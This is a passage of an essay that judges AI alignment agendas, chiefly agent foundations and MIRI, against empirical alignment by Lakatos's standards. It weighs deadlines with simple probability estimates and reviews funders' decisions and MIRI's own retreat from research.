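In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Johannes Branahl proposes a third verdict, for programmes that have stopped moving through no fault of their own. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

- its own researchers accept that it has gone too long without empirical success to count as progressive
- no rival is getting ahead on the same problems
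- the obstacle lies outside the theory, as when nobody can afford the experiment
- people in the field still think the problem is worth a lot of effort

Branahl takes his examples from fundamental physics, where the decisive experiments may need energies that no machine will reach for generations. He means "stagnant" as a neutral verdict, because nobody can yet say whether a stagnant programme is promising, so nobody should discard it.

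Johansson and Matsubara (2009) judge string theory more harshly in *String Theory and General Methodology*. String theorists had hoped to derive the constants of nature from first principles, but they got a vast number of possible values, and some responded by proposing a vast number of universes, each with its own constants. Johansson and Matsubara consider the programme degenerating because theorists were changing the theory in response to facts already known and had produced no new testable prediction. But they don't tell anyone to leave it, because they see no progressive rival. They also doubt that any philosopher could say for certain when to give up on a programme, since that would require solving the problem of induction, that is, explaining what entitles us to infer the future from the past.

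Agent foundations had a fair claim to Branahl's third condition in 2014, when there were no capable general AI systems to study, but its claim is much weaker now. A gap in the theory, rather than an obstacle outside it, prevents anyone from testing whether a language model is an infra-Bayesian reasoner. Someone interested only in superintelligence can still say that the subject matter doesn't exist.

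The fourth condition looks like a mistake. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* lists social support, money and the number of active researchers among the signs of scientific value. Two programmes with identical records would then get different verdicts if only one was fashionable, and a field that holds conferences for 35 people would be judged poorly whatever it had achieved.

### What a deadline changes

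Astronomers took almost three hundred years to detect the apparent shift in the stars' positions that Copernicus's theory implied, and the delay did no harm. Many alignment researchers think they have to finish before somebody builds an AI much more capable than people, so a later success would be of little use to them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a programme without success has a 5% chance of recovering in any given year. The chance that it has not recovered after n years is 0.95ⁿ, so it has a 23% chance of recovering within 5 years and a 64% chance within 20. Engineers also need time to put a theory to use. If that takes three years, the programme must recover at least three years before the deadline for its theory to be used in time.

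| Years until the deadline | Recovers before it | Recovers at least three years before it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 58% |

The three-year delay reduces a programme's chance of success by more than half under the short deadline and by less than a tenth under the long one.

A funder also has to consider that the programme may never recover. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that its yearly chance of success is 5% and that it is zero. Twelve years then pass without a success. This would happen with probability 0.95¹², or 54%, if the yearly chance were 5%, and with certainty if it were zero. She should now put the probability that the chance is 5% at 0.54/1.54, or 35%. Her probability of a success in the next five years has fallen from 11% at the start to 8%.

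Twelve years without a success therefore changed the funder's estimate surprisingly little, which supports Feyerabend. If successes are rare even in a healthy programme, their absence is weak evidence that something is wrong with it. The deadline affects the estimate far more. Before the wait, the same funder would have put the chance of recovery at 32% within twenty years but only 11% within five. A short deadline is thus a better reason to leave agent foundations than the time already spent without success.

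People disagree about how much time there is and how much work remains. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done and not on course to be finished in time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports on researchers who have become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Transformer thinks these researchers are too optimistic. If they are right, the deadline is less worrying, but the problem the formal agendas were meant to solve is also less serious.

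A small chance of success doesn't show that anyone should stop, either. If hundreds of people already work on another approach, ten more may add little there, while ten people could double the effort on a neglected theory. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly in 2017 that MIRI's work was useful as part of a portfolio because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, even if those assumptions were probably wrong.

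### Whether empirical alignment is a rival

Most alignment researchers belong to the empirical programme, which works on existing models. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Companies use RLHF in their chatbots, so the empirical programme is far ahead in getting engineers to adopt its methods.

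Lakatos required a rival programme to explain what the old one explained and also predict something more. Empirical researchers haven't tried to say what a sensible prior would be for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, so they can't have answered that question better than formal researchers have. The formal and empirical programmes therefore hardly compete in Lakatos's sense, but they do compete for staff and money. Both also claim to help make AI safe, and most funders care only about that claim.

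Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, denies that the empirical programme is making progress on that. He begins with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He then imagines two newcomers. Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it knows even if something has tampered with the sensors its trainers rely on. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the researchers who stay will be like Bob, whether or not the problems they work on matter.

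He adds that people flinch from hard problems and find a justification afterwards. To fix this, he would recruit people with about as much technical knowledge as a postdoctoral physicist, who he thinks can see where to start, and let them form a mostly separate community.

The story about selection is plausible, and it is a warning to anyone who uses Lakatos's test, because Bob wins if we simply count successes. But Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones. He explicitly assumes that they aren't and links to other posts for the arguments, so readers who doubt this assumption are told why they are wrong before they are shown that they are. The same selection also affects theorists, since people working on Wentworth's own agenda competed to lower the multiple in the natural latents theorem.

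A hostile reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of problems people can solve. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, who had observed that most work in many fields is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao compared Wentworth's complaint to one that has aged badly, in which linguists and computer-vision researchers said that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so were no progress towards real intelligence. A more favourable reviewer liked the description of flinching but thought that researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without attacking the whole problem directly.

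Adam Shai, who led the work that found the fractal in a small transformer, gave what is probably the best advice. He disagrees with much of the mainstream himself, but thinks that anyone who does so has to show they are right, preferably by doing the same work better. The mainstream finds structure in real networks, and it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful ideas. His own research shows that theorists can do this without giving up the theory.

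Richard Ngo instead criticises the empirical programme's research strategy, though he grants in *What just happened* that its central forecast was right. Paul Christiano, who had also written some of the early mathematics of agent foundations, argued in the 2010s that people might build artificial general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and so far they have been getting closer in that way. In theory, Christiano proposed combining many imitations of a human into a system that is more capable and still safe, but according to Ngo, the engineering soon had little to do with this proposal. Researchers used RLHF to make models more helpful, and people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it to those of an ordinary 175-billion-parameter model. Ngo sees little in the papers on this work that a company interested only in capability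 would have done differently.

Ngo doesn't cite Lakatos for this, but the charge is in effect that the work has made a degenerating problem-shift, from controlling systems more capable than their makers to making present systems pleasant to use. It is too early to say whether it is fair, because that depends on whether the methods still work on much stronger systems. Christiano has defended the work and doubts that RLHF made much difference to ChatGPT's success.

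Ngo also thinks the two programmes need not be rivals. He now works on agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people will build without understanding them. He says MIRI and Christiano both assumed that a theory of intelligence would be useful mainly for building an aligned AI from scratch. The change of aim looks like an improvement, and it makes agent foundations easier to judge, because its methods should eventually work on networks that already exist.

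### What funders and MIRI decided

Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, had to make this judgement in 2016. It found MIRI's research hard to evaluate, so it organised a review of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. After the review, it gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations". According to MIRI (2016), this was its largest grant to date.

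Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) gives the reasons. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought agent foundations had less potential to reduce the risks than other research did. They also agreed that agent foundations was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. This is the deadline argument, and a decade later deep learning does look like the route. In MIRI's favour, the funder counted the institute's early work in describing the alignment problem, its effect on the supply of researchers, and the chance that its research would improve, none of which is a success of the mathematics.

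A year later the funder raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) repeats the earlier doubts about the approach, but a well-regarded machine-learning researcher had since written the funder a very positive review of logical induction. The theorem therefore helped change the funder's decision, although the reviewer's opinion couldn't settle whether it would ever make an AI safer.

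Daniel Dewey, whose complaint about Solomonoff's reasoner and AIXI appears in Rice and Manheim, led the funder's technical work on AI safety. Explaining his own view in 2017, he noted that few AI researchers had taken up MIRI's approach, and thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason as people do. He still concluded that MIRI was about the right size. He was also among the outsiders who recommended MIRI as a good place to give in its 2016 appeal, *MIRI update and fundraising case*. His example shows that one can judge a programme weaker than a rival and still support it.

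Ngo's retrospective is scathing about these decisions. He reports that the funder that gave MIRI $3.75 million gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI in the same year. He objects that Dewey deferred to the taste of AI researchers who didn't yet take the risks of general AI seriously. This is a good objection to one of Dewey's reasons, because people who had never thought about a problem could hardly have a useful opinion on how to solve it, but it doesn't affect Dewey's comparison with learning from humans.

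Ngo also thinks that MIRI's early warnings were strong evidence that it understood the subject deeply. The warnings deserve credit, but MIRI reached them by informal argument, and one doesn't need Löb's theorem to see that a very capable AI might be dangerous. The theorems therefore get no credit for the warnings, just as the existence proof in general equilibrium theory gets no credit for the successes of labour economics.

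His positive case is that science advances through new concepts, that agent foundations is the only part of alignment that consistently looks for them, and that their quality is often hard to judge until later. He admits he has a stake in the field, but says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety, so he is at least not defending a lifelong commitment. He is probably right about the history. But defenders of any programme without results can say that its results are hard to recognise, even if it never produces any. The argument can therefore justify patience with agent foundations only if something else distinguishes it from those other programmes.

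MIRI has judged its own work more harshly than most funders did. In 2017 it began a second, mostly private line of research. At the end of 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Lakatos asked for this kind of admission, but because of the secrecy, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas had failed or only MIRI's attempt to carry them out.

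In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year. Unlike the 2020 announcement, which was a judgement about a research programme, this one was mostly about how little time MIRI thought was left. Someone who expects slower progress in AI could therefore accept all of MIRI's views on the mathematics and continue the research. Many people apparently missed this distinction. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported complained that they took its surrender to mean that every such approach was doomed. The researcher also thought MIRI was partly responsible for its own failure, because it had engaged too little with earlier work in other fields.

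### When theorems become cheap

All these people assumed that proofs take a lot of skilled work, but AI is reducing the amount needed. A steady output of theorems used to be modest evidence that a programme was healthy, since skilled people had chosen to spend months on them. It is much weaker evidence if a machine can do most of the work. Lakatos warned that a programme can look busy by solving problems of its own making, and with AI a small group could do that on a far larger scale than Carnap's followers could. It therefore matters more who posed a problem and when. The number of failed attempts also matters more. Mathematicians have rarely published it, but anyone who runs a model on a fixed list of problems can easily report it.

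Making proofs easier to produce also helps the formal agendas, because it can settle a programme's own questions sooner. Lorell's AI-assisted proof of the natural latents conjecture followed one that had failed because of a hidden flaw. Lean had verified the new proof, so nobody had to look for another.

Other questions in agent theory are precise enough for the same treatment, including the two undecided properties of the logical induction algorithm, the best multiple in the natural latents theorem, and the gap between Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret.

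Help of this kind would raise the yearly chance of recovery in the earlier calculation. If it went from 5% to 20%, the chance within five years would rise from 23% to 67%. That increase is too hopeful for most of the agendas, because their hardest problems are not yet mathematical statements. A model can't prove the right theorem about what would happen if the robot took the other road until somebody decides what the theorem should say. Newer models may help with that too, but a proof checker can't verify that a definition captures what people meant. If the same models speed up AI research in general, they also bring the deadline closer.

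Faster proofs will make it harder for researchers to answer criticism by asking for more time. When a programme has many precise open problems, its researchers can say that its success depends on solving them. If machines solve most of these problems within a few years and nobody outside the programme finds a use for the answers, the researchers will no longer be able to blame the programme's lack of success on the difficulty of the mathematics.
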